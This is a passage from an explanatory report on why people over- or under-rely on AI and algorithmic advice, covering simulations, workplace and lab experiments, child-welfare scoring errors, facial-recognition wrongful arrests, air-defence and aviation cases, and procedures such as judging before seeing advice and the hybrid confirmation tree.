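The right-hand side rises with *u*, but its slope is never more than θ*s*/4. If θ*s* is below 4, the slope is always less than 1, so when a few more people become careless, they influence even fewer others. The increase then dies away, and the population has only one stable state. If θ*s* is above 4, a small increase in carelessness can grow, and the population may have two stable states, one mostly careful and one mostly careless.

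It has two only if being careful has a moderate advantage. With θ = 10 and *s* = 0.6, θ*s* is 6, and solving the equation gives these results:

| Advantage of being careful (*c*) | Share accepting answers unchecked once the population settles |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 7% or 93%, depending on where it starts |
| 0.4 | 2% |

Two stable states exist only when *c* is between about 0.26 and 0.34. Below that range nearly everyone becomes careless wherever the population starts, and above it nearly everyone stays careful. A θ*s* above 4 is therefore necessary for sudden tipping but not sufficient.

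In the full simulation, Biswas found no sudden tipping even when θ*s* was well above 4. Checking declined smoothly as social influence grew stronger, and populations that began with high or low trust ended in the same state. The agents differed, and the advantage of being careful kept changing as they learned, which blurred the threshold. Biswas therefore expects checking in real workplaces to decline gradually, which would be harder to notice than a collapse.

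Checking can also become rare when θ*s* is low. When *s* was 0.3, θ*s* was only 3, and agents verified 4% of the time. The condition determines whether a population could jump between two states, but checking can disappear without a jump.

### Making checking visible

Starting from that population, Biswas tried three remedies. The table shows how they affected checking and regret, which here means the average value agents lost by not choosing the best option.

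| Change | Choices to verify | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking costs a quarter as much | 12% | 0.24 |
| Social influence is 60% as strong | 17% | 0.20 |
| Agents also see who verifies | 100% | 0.07 |

When verification was made visible, agents that saw others checking found checking more attractive. Eventually all of them checked, and overreliance fell from 0.49 to zero. The same peer influence had earlier suppressed checking.

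The comparison, however, favours making checking visible. Biswas gave seeing a contact check more than three times as much influence as seeing one not check, and weaker settings brought only a partial recovery. The figures may also understate the benefit of making checking easier. Easier checking raises the value of the best choice, so agents who still don't check fall further short of it, even if they are no worse off than before.

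### AI use among colleagues at Microsoft

Evidence from one workplace suggests that AI use spreads between colleagues. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied software engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026. It recorded when each engineer first tried Copilot CLI, an AI coding agent, and which colleagues had used it in the previous two weeks.

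An engineer's odds of trying the tool in a given week were 82% higher if their direct manager had used it. They were 54% higher if at least a quarter of the colleagues with whom they exchanged code reviews had used it, compared with none. The link was strongest for the wider group of engineers under the same manager's manager, with odds 216% higher if more than a quarter of them had used the tool. For someone with a 2% chance of trying it otherwise, this would mean a chance of about 6%.

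Murphy-Hill and colleagues allowed for differences between weeks and between large divisions of the company, but engineers in the same group also share projects, deadlines and instructions. Any of these could lead them to try a tool at about the same time even if they don't influence one another. The study measured whether an engineer's colleagues used the tool, but not whether the engineer saw them using it. It also measured adoption rather than reliance, and an engineer who starts using an AI agent because everyone else does may still check every line it writes.

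### When an evaluator can see who relies on AI

Social pressure can also make people use AI less. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, and had usable data from 449. For each image, workers chose a category and then saw a recommendation from an AI they knew was right 85% of the time. If the recommendation differed from their choice, they could switch to it. The job paid $10, and workers knew that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human-resources specialist.

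Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups. The first group read that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. The second read that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The third read everything the second did, and also that the specialist knew about their good record on Upwork. All three groups read that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be if they repeated the AI-assisted task, so they had no obvious reason to hide their use of the AI.

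The reassurance in the third group made no difference, so the table combines the two groups whose AI use was visible.

| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (all images) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Every difference except the one in first answers was statistically significant. Workers whose AI use was visible rejected more recommendations and performed worse as a result, losing roughly 63 correct answers for every 100 extra recommendations they rejected. They were no better at choosing which ones to reject. When Almog reversed a random 14% of the switches made by workers whose AI use was hidden, their average improvement from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points for workers whose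 AI use was visible.

Almog explains the result with a simple threshold. Suppose a worker is sure of an answer with probability *p*, and the AI's answer is right with probability κ. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever *p* is below κ. One who expects the evaluator to penalise reliance on AI will switch only when:

*p* < κ − λ

Here λ is the expected penalty, measured in accuracy. If κ is 0.85 and λ is 0.10, a worker who is 80% sure of their own answer will reject the AI's answer even though it is more likely to be right. In workplaces that reward the use of AI, λ is negative, which also lowers accuracy because workers accept recommendations even when their own answers are better.

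The workers had some reason to expect a penalty for using AI, because they imposed one themselves. Almog asked 93 of those who returned for the second job to score other workers based on their accuracy and AI use. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised the score by 1 point, and each extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Under the threshold formula, a worker facing that penalty would keep any answer they were at least 49% sure of. The evaluators earned more if the people they rated highly did well, so they may have penalized AI use because they thought someone who reached the same accuracy with less help was more capable, rather than because they disapproved of using AI.

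What the workers feared is less certain. After the task, they chose one quality for the employer to praise in public feedback on their profile. Of the workers whose AI use had been hidden, 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 25.8% of the others. But the researchers had told the second group that the feedback would mention their AI use and that heavy reliance might concern future employers, which partly suggested the worry that the question was meant to measure.

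*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) found the effect even when the researcher's opinion of participants' AI use could not affect their pay. In this earlier experiment, 220 online participants did the same kind of task and then had a short video call with the researcher to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half of them knew that the researcher would also review how much they had used the AI. They switched to its answers on 39.5% of images, compared with 44.0% for the others, and their accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9%. More of them also said they felt uncomfortable about the call (42 people, compared with 27). Only participants from ethnic minorities seemed to react, but the larger Upwork experiment found no such difference, so the pattern may be due to chance.

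In these experiments, social pressure worked against automation bias, but the AI was so accurate that resisting it did harm. With a less reliable AI, the same reluctance would prevent some commission errors, though it would not necessarily lead to better checking. The Upwork workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were not significantly more accurate, and the workers spent no more time considering the AI's recommendation.

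### Norms set by colleagues and supervisors

Workers in Almog's study could only guess what their evaluators, who were strangers, approved of, but employees can often see what their colleagues and managers do. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked whether it matters who sets the example.

The 245 participants, all living in the United Kingdom, imagined being new employees at a consulting firm who had to write a market analysis. They could ask a senior analyst for help or use an AI tool such as ChatGPT. They read which option either their colleagues or their superior usually chose, and then which one they themselves had chosen. In every version of the scenario, the client complained about the report. Participants rated how much they regretted the choice on a scale from 1 to 5.

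| Choice in the story | What others usually did | Regret when colleagues set the norm | Regret when the superior set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | Asked the analyst | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Used AI | Used AI | 3.82 | 4.01 |
| Asked the analyst | Used AI | 3.10 | 3.42 |
| Asked the analyst | Asked the analyst | 3.13 | 3.28 |

On average, people felt 0.25 points more regret when they broke the norm and 0.89 points more when they used AI. The effect of the norm came almost entirely from people who had used AI, who felt about half a point less regret if others used it too. Those who had asked the analyst felt about the same whatever others did. In an office where everyone uses AI, people may therefore feel safer using it without feeling uncomfortable asking a person.

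Overall regret did not differ significantly between norms set by colleagues and norms set by a superior. That comparison doesn't directly test whether people regret breaking a superior's norm more, but the averages in the table suggest that they don't. Breaking the norm added about 0.24 points of regret when colleagues had set it and 0.22 when the superior had. However, the superior in the story only set an example and gave no instruction, and participants had no real boss to disappoint.

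When AI was the norm, participants who had asked the analyst often wrote that the analyst was to blame for the bad report. Kornowicz and colleagues conclude that people blame technology less readily than they blame humans, which makes AI a poor excuse. This counts against the idea that people follow a program to have something to blame. The idea might still apply in the benefits office, where management, not the reviewer, chose the scoring program.

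Kornowicz and colleagues modelled their study on earlier experiments that had found a larger effect of norms, strong enough to make people prefer algorithms where algorithms were usual. They suggest that the difference may be due to the stakes in the earlier scenarios, some of which were medical. Their study also measured regret in imagined situations, which is only an indirect guide to behaviour, since no participant chose whether to use AI.

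### Why approval matters

A reviewer in an office sees what colleagues do, like Biswas's agents, and knows that someone will see the reviewer's own choices, like Almog's workers. These two influences may have opposite effects on how much the reviewer relies on the program. In the terms of Biswas's model, a reviewer who sees 80% of colleagues accept scores unchecked might feel a pull of 0.24 towards doing the same. If the reviewer also expects relying on the program to lose them more than 0.24 in colleagues' respect, the two influences together discourage reliance.

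Whether colleagues increase or reduce each other's reliance on AI therefore depends on what the group approves and disapproves of. If colleagues look down on any use of AI, they discourage people who check its answers as well as those who don't, and may drive both to work without it. If they object only to unchecked use, they make checking relatively more attractive.

The studies of people support some of the model's assumptions. The vignette study and, less strongly, the Microsoft data suggest that people find AI more acceptable when those around them use it. Beck and colleagues found that people corrected fewer AI errors when doing so took more work, which fits how Biswas models the effort of checking. Almog's experiments show that the model omits an important factor, people's wish not to look dependent on AI.

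The main results depend on the assumptions that people check an AI's answers less when they see colleagues not checking, and more when they see colleagues checking. None of these studies tested either assumption. Testing them would require having people work with the same AI over many sessions and varying only whether they could see how often their colleagues checked its answers.

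## Evidence from systems in use

Most participants in the experiments described so far could lose at most a small bonus. People who make decisions about real children or arrests have stronger reasons to check a machine's output, though they may have less time to do it and a supervisor to satisfy. It is hard to find out whether they behave like laboratory participants, because researchers can't ethically give them wrong advice on purpose. In one American county, however, a software fault caused an algorithm to give wrong advice to the people using it.

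### Wrong scores in child-welfare screening

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. For each call, a worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a program that uses public records to predict how likely the children are to be reported again or removed from their home. The program turns its predictions into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the program marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

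*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares decisions from before and after the program was introduced, using 11,802 calls that workers could choose whether to investigate. Workers investigated about 45% of calls in both periods, probably because the county investigates as many as its resources allow. But their choice of calls changed. They investigated 58% of the calls that met the program's standard for a mandatory investigation before it was introduced and 71% afterward, so they were not simply ignoring the program.

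The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of real values, so workers had seen wrong scores. Most were close to the correct score, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the program should have displayed and compared them with the workers' decisions.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls displayed as mandatory | 66% |
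| Calls wrongly displayed as mandatory | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers often noticed when a displayed score was too low. Among calls with the same displayed score, they were more likely to investigate those with a higher correct score. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. The investigations mostly supported their judgment. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

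This is good evidence against the simplest form of automation bias, in which people look only at the machine's output. The supervisor rule strengthens the evidence, because workers still dropped 43% of the calls the program had wrongly marked, even though dropping a mandatory call took extra effort and exposed them to a superior's judgment.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the call and look up the family's records themselves, and that they had learned to do the job without a score. Workers hired after the program arrived may not have the same skill. The program gave no reasons for its scores. If it had, workers might have noticed the fault, or they might have decided they didn't need to open the records.

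The study does not rule out that the wrong scores influenced workers. Workers investigated 45% of all calls and a larger share of those that met the standard for a mandatory investigation, so they investigated less than 45% of the rest. They investigated 57% of the calls wrongly marked as meeting the standard, so the false label may have led to some unnecessary investigations. But many of these calls may have fallen just short of the threshold, and workers investigate such calls more often anyway. Workers were also worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except at the very top of the scale.

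It isn't clear why introducing the program raised the share of high-risk calls that workers investigated from 58% to 71%, if they investigated those calls equally often whatever the screen showed. Perhaps the fault mainly affected families where the danger was obvious from other evidence. It replaced real entries with zeros, so it could only distort the scores of families who had something in their records, and workers could still read those records.

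Two further limits make it harder to separate the biases. The "correct" score is only what the program would have displayed without the fault, and it may itself be wrong about a family's risk. The data also contain only the final decision, so a worker who wanted to drop a call but expected the supervisor to refuse looks the same as one who believed the score.

### Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition matches

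Police in the United States have made a different kind of error with facial-recognition software. The software compares a photograph of an unknown suspect with a database and returns a list of similar faces. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is the wrong person. An officer or analyst therefore has to choose a face or reject them all, and then look for other evidence.

Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have followed false face recognition matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counted at least nine documented cases by March 2026. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists 14 people by name. The ACLU is an advocacy group that has represented some of those arrested.

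Two cases missing from their list appear to bring the total to 16. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man whom the Jacksonville sheriff's office wrongly identified. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports on Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to continue, ruling that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

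The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 of the 23 police departments whose records were detailed enough to judge had arrested people on the basis of a facial recognition match without independent evidence, mostly against their own rules. The Florence department had done so in four cases.

An officer may doubt a match but skip the check to close the case, so a skipped check does not prove automation bias. The 2019 arrest of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey is a stronger example because better evidence, DNA and fingerprints from the scene, pointed to someone else. Yet Garvie (2023) reports that the detective's only further step was to compare the suspect's photograph with Parks's mugshot.

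Some experimental evidence also supports this explanation. The Washington Post describes a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the print was at the top of a computer's list.

### From match to arrest in the Gatlin case

The Post also reconstructed the case of Christopher Gatlin, using court records and police body camera video. In late 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. Months later, a transit detective, Matthew Shute, still had no suspect, so he uploaded a blurry image of one attacker to facial recognition software. A hood and surgical mask hid part of the man's face. The software returned several possible matches, and Shute built a case against one of them, Gatlin, although the city's policy warned officers not to rely on a match alone.

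Here a person accepted the machine's error, and automation bias is a plausible reason. But the software had offered several faces, so Shute's own judgment also played a part.

In August 2021, officers showed Feldman photographs of six men. Feldman had a brain injury from the attack and had told the officers he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. The detectives did not immediately accept this choice, and Feldman brought Gatlin's photograph back, saying he wasn't sure which of the two men had attacked him. A second detective, Matthew Welle, asked about the attacker's complexion and encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman then picked Gatlin and looked at Welle, who said "Okay!" and told him to sign the photograph.

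At this step the influence came from people. Feldman later said he felt "cornered", which suggests normative influence. But someone who can't remember an attacker might also treat a detective's hints as information. Welle's motive is harder to judge, because he may have trusted the software, Shute, or both.

The formal complaint stated only that Gatlin "has been identified", so anyone relying on it could not have known that the identification began with software or that the witness had first chosen someone else. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024 a judge watched the video and immediately excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

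### When a witness agrees with the software

A witness can repeat the software's mistake without any pressure from the police. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in court in support of Porcha Woodruff, describes how this happened in Detroit. Police searched a database of several million arrest photographs for a carjacking suspect, and the software returned 73 candidates. They put one of these, an old photograph of Woodruff, in a lineup with five photographs that an officer had picked by hand. The witness chose Woodruff, who was innocent.

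This choice was weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect from a lineup 60% of the time, and an innocent suspect who looks no more like the culprit than the others do 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by 60/10 = 6. But if software found the suspect by searching millions of faces for the one most like the culprit's, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 50% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds by only 60/50 = 1.2.

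In this example, the software and the witness make correlated errors because the same resemblance misleads both. Neither automation bias nor social bias explains the witness's mistake, since the witness has not seen the match and is not deferring to anyone. An officer who treats the witness as independent confirmation is largely counting the same resemblance twice.

According to the ACLU, witnesses picked the wrong person in all three known Detroit cases. Courts may still accept such evidence. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a federal judge found Woodruff's arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit against the officer because her lawyer had not shown the officer lacked probable cause.

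People can also pass on a match without saying that it came from software. Yu and Wessler report that a bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that facial-recognition software had identified Kimberlee Williams as a fraud suspect. The investigator told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her and that she was a suspect in the first county's case. If those officers knew nothing more, they were trusting what appeared to be other people's judgment, although all three forces were relying on the same software match.

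The detectives also compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked alike, but the software had selected Williams because of that resemblance. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

### Training and procedure in air defence and aviation

Before any particular decision arises, organisations can influence how much people rely on a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American air-defence systems that do much the same work, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help to classify them, and can fire without a human command.

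The US Army made automatic firing the default mode of its Patriot missile system, and critics said that the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgment. The system's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target.

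These were commission errors, and training and procedure probably contributed. But crews had very little time to decide, and rejecting a correct missile warning could also have cost lives. A policy of trusting the system might therefore have been reasonable overall, even though it led to these deaths.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several sailors help to identify each radar contact, and a 1991 training manual warned them that identification equipment might malfunction. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

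This error was closer to underreliance than to automation bias. Involving several people did not prevent it, just as a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's simulator. One sailor's mistaken report may have influenced how others read their displays, which would be social bias. But the ship was already fighting Iranian vessels and had received warnings of an attack, so several sailors may have made the same mistake independently.

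Because the two services use such similar machines, the contrast between them suggests that an organisation's rules affect how much people rely on the machines. The contrast is weak evidence of the size of the effect, since it rests on a few disasters in different conflicts. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the airliner was destroyed, so it may describe lessons from that event rather than the training the crew had received.

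In civil aviation, Kahn and colleagues contrast Airbus, whose software prevents pilots from exceeding certain limits, with Boeing, whose pilots can override them. Both approaches have good safety records. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, despite a correct warning among many other alerts. Years of relying on automation may have weakened the skills they needed when it stopped. Like the other crashes Kahn and colleagues describe, this one involved problems other than following a wrong instruction.

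Boeing added software to stabilise the 737 Max but did not explain it well to pilots, who could not learn how far to trust a system they hardly knew existed. When the software failed, pilots did not respond as the company had assumed they would. Two crashes killed 346 people.

Organisations can also keep trusting a machine long after the evidence suggests it is faulty. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Each additional accusation should have made a software fault seem more likely, since theft by hundreds of branch managers was improbable. The available account does not show how many officials trusted the system themselves and how many went along with colleagues.

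### What case reports leave out

People investigate arrests and crashes because something went wrong, so we can't use the resulting reports to work out how often people accept a machine's mistakes. Suppose one police force receives 1,000 false matches and another receives 20, and each wrongly arrests ten people. The first force rejected 99% of its false matches and the second rejected half, but a list of wrongful arrests would make them look the same. The child-welfare study avoids this problem because it includes calls that workers handled well.

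Wrongful arrests may also stay hidden. The Washington Post found that police and prosecutors rarely disclose their use of facial recognition, and that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure. The known cases are therefore too few and too selective to represent all wrongful arrests or ordinary police work.

Case reports also rarely show what each person would have decided alone. The Gatlin case is a partial exception because the video recorded Feldman's first choice. Without it, the court would have had only a signed photograph of Gatlin and the recollections of the people present.

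### Records that would separate the two biases

To find out why staff accept wrong scores, an organisation would need to record each person's judgment before they see the score or anyone else's opinion. Some medical screening programmes already collect such judgments by having two people read each image separately. The organisation would also need to record when each person opened the score, the underlying evidence and any colleague's notes.

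The record of a decision should include what was on the screen at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the effects of the fault only because the county had kept the scores that workers saw, which nobody could recreate later. For facial recognition, the record should include the original image, the full list of candidates and the name of whoever chose from it. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* describes a legal settlement that now requires Detroit's examiners to disclose important details of their searches to detectives, courts and lawyers.

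With these records, the benefits office could sort the cases in which a reviewer wrongly confirmed fraud despite the payslip in the file:

| What the record shows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The reviewer first found no fraud, then changed after seeing only the score | Automation bias |
| The reviewer kept that first answer after seeing the score, then changed after reading a colleague's opinion | Social bias |
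| The reviewer never saw the score, but changed after a colleague who had seen it endorsed a finding of fraud | Social bias that spread the program's error |
| The reviewer found fraud before seeing the score or the colleague's opinion | Neither |
| The reviewer saw the score and the colleague's opinion together | Impossible to separate |

Even good records leave some doubt about why a reviewer followed a colleague, though asking the reviewer in confidence afterwards would help to settle it. The office should also record requests to override the score, including those a supervisor refuses, so that it doesn't mistake obedience to a supervisor for trust in the program.

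Collecting the records could change the behaviour they measure. Deutsch and Gerard found that people who had written down an answer conformed less, and workers in Almog's study used AI less when an evaluator could see that they had used it. The office could measure the influence of the score and the colleague more reliably by randomly varying which one reviewers see first.

Few police departments' records come close to this standard. Of the 40 departments that gave The Washington Post records of arrests involving facial recognition, 17 provided too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match.

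## Methods that keep judgments independent

A benefits office could prevent some mistakes by recording each reviewer's judgment before showing the score. This should protect reviewers from the machine's influence, because they have already read the file and have their own answer to compare with the score. Hiding colleagues' answers should protect them from their colleagues' influence. Either change would also help the office learn what causes its mistakes. If errors fall when reviewers judge before seeing the score, even though they still know what their colleagues think, the score was probably causing some of them. If errors fall only when the office hides colleagues' answers, conformity is the more likely cause.

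### Judging before seeing the advice

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) studied 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to test whether it helps to answer before seeing AI recommendations. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the silence showed a lack of engagement.

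One group answered a scenario before reading an AI recommendation, then gave a final answer. Another group saw the recommendation with the scenario, answered, and could then revise. Half of the recommendations were right, and the other half contained a planted error. Yan excluded 22 people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
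| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. When the advice was misleading, trainees who saw it before judging also did significantly worse than a third group that had no AI, while those who judged first did not. Everyone worked alone, so influence from colleagues can't explain the result, and automation bias is the natural explanation.

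When the AI's advice is correct, judging first may do more harm than the small raw difference suggests. After adjustment for participants' earlier performance, the best estimate is a loss of 4 or 5 percentage points for those who judged first, though the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 3. On the adjusted estimate, judging first helps overall only if the AI is right less than about 78% of the time. On the raw percentages in the table, the limit is about 94%. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time. Few offices would keep such a tool, so the overall benefit at work would probably be smaller than in the experiment.

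It is also unclear why judging first helped. Trainees may have read the scenario more carefully, or they may have become reluctant to abandon an answer they had recorded, as Deutsch and Gerard's subjects were. They still used the AI's advice, changing a wrong answer to the right one in 19.5% of the cases with correct advice and a right answer to a wrong one in 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice. Yan did not measure attention or commitment, and the two groups' procedures differed in more than order, since only the group that saw advice first was prompted to reread the scenario.

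### Changing when the advice appears

An office could also let reviewers decide whether to see the advice, or show it only when it contradicts their judgment. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a program that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the program's answer alongside half of the pairs and had to ask for it on the rest. They asked only 26.5% of the time, and when they did, they tended to follow the answer whether it was right or wrong. Without asking, they avoided some of the program's mistakes but made more of their own. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

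In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the program's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. When the program was right and they were wrong, they kept their wrong answer 40.8% of the time, which is substantial underreliance. When they were right and the program was wrong, they kept their answer 83.9% of the time. The table compares their errors, as a share of all decisions, with those they made when the advice appeared with the photographs.

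| | Advice with the photographs | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong although the program was right | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Wrong after seeing the program's wrong answer | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the program's mistake without seeing its answer | not applicable | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The experiment with advice on request fits this conclusion, but the table fits it less well, because people who answered first rejected a large share of the correct advice they saw but saw so little of it that they made fewer errors of this kind in total.

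People who answered first were also only partly protected against the program's mistakes. On about a quarter of the pairs that the program got wrong, they made the same mistake unaided, so no disagreement prompted them to look again. Counting these cases, they did significantly worse on the program's mistakes than people who saw its answer from the start. This comparison rests on few cases, because the program was wrong on only three of every 40 pairs.

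### Hiding colleagues' answers

None of these participants worked with colleagues, so the experiments can't show whether hiding other people's answers works. The argument for hiding them relies on the conformity experiments and on the earlier example of three reviewers, in which copying made a wrong rating about 11 times as likely to get through. Hiding the first reviewer's answer prevents the others from copying it directly, whether they would do so for approval, out of trust or to save effort.

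Hiding colleagues' answers also hides useful information. A reviewer who never hears that a colleague noticed the payslip may miss it. The office can avoid most of this loss by collecting private answers first and letting people compare reasons afterwards, much as the logic-puzzle teams did. The office could also show that a colleague had opened the file without showing what that colleague decided, because Biswas's simulation suggests that visible checking encourages more checking.

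### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a procedure that protects against both influences:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that answer is final.

Two people each judge the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the second does not see the first person's judgment. At least one of them always supports the final decision, which matters where the law requires human oversight.

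To calculate how accurate the tree is, suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *m*, and that their errors are independent. The final answer is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability *h* × *m*.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability *h* × (1 − *m*) × *h*.
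- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − *h*) × *m* × *h*.

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the total is:

0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826

The tree is therefore right 82.6% of the time, more often than the AI or either person alone. The first person and the AI disagree in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases, so the office needs an average of 1.38 people per case. A majority vote among three people, in which the third judges only if the first two disagree, would need an average of 2.42 people per case and be right 78.4% of the time.

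The tree does not always beat the AI. It overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, which helps if they are right and hurts if they are wrong. The help outweighs the harm when *h*² × (1 − *m*) is greater than (1 − *h*)² × *m*, or equivalently:

*m* / (1 − *m*) < (*h* / (1 − *h*))²

If two people are each right 70% of the time, they will overrule the AI correctly more often than wrongly only if the AI is right less than about 84.5% of the time.

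### Comparing the tree with ordinary advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. It used ten existing datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, though in four of them the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. In the main results, the tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, but the lowest figure in a supplementary table is 20%.

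Berger and colleagues simulated the tree by combining answers that people had given without AI, so nobody used it in these studies. In a real office, the second reviewer would know that the first reviewer and the AI had disagreed, and might take more care or try to guess what each had said. The tree also takes more human work, so some of its advantage may come from the extra person. Berger and colleagues did not test adding a second person to ordinary AI advice.

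The data suggest that the tree's advantage does not come from preventing people from following wrong advice. The table covers cases in which the first person and the AI initially disagreed.

| | Share of all cases | Person with advice ended with the right answer | Second person in the tree gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

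People who received correct opposing advice adopted it only 34% of the time, so underreliance caused much of the loss. The second person in the tree had no earlier answer to defend and reached the AI's correct answer about twice as often. But when the AI was wrong, the tree did worse than ordinary advice. By these rounded figures, the tree gains about 7.8 points in the first row and loses about 4.3 in the second. The net gain of 3.5 points is close to the measured average.

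Some of this underreliance may come from having people record their own answer before they see the advice, which protects against automation bias. People did this in several of the datasets, and committing to an answer may have made them slower to accept a correction. The tree avoids this problem by referring the disagreement to someone else.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also reports considerable underreliance. Participants overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. When an AI is usually right, people have more chances to override correct advice than wrong advice, so these figures alone don't show that participants judged the advice badly. But more detailed advice did not help them distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

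The tree does poorly when the AI is wrong because the AI's answer becomes the final decision if either person independently makes the same mistake. If each person makes that mistake with probability 0.3, the final decision is wrong with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Across the ten datasets, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the tree is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and in these datasets the AI was right 77% of the time. An office that cares much more about false accusations than about missed fraud might still prefer a different rule.

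Even when the AI explained its advice, the tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 conditions and less accurate in three. All three came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A second person who does little better than chance can't settle disagreements well, and people in that study would have done better by following the AI more often.

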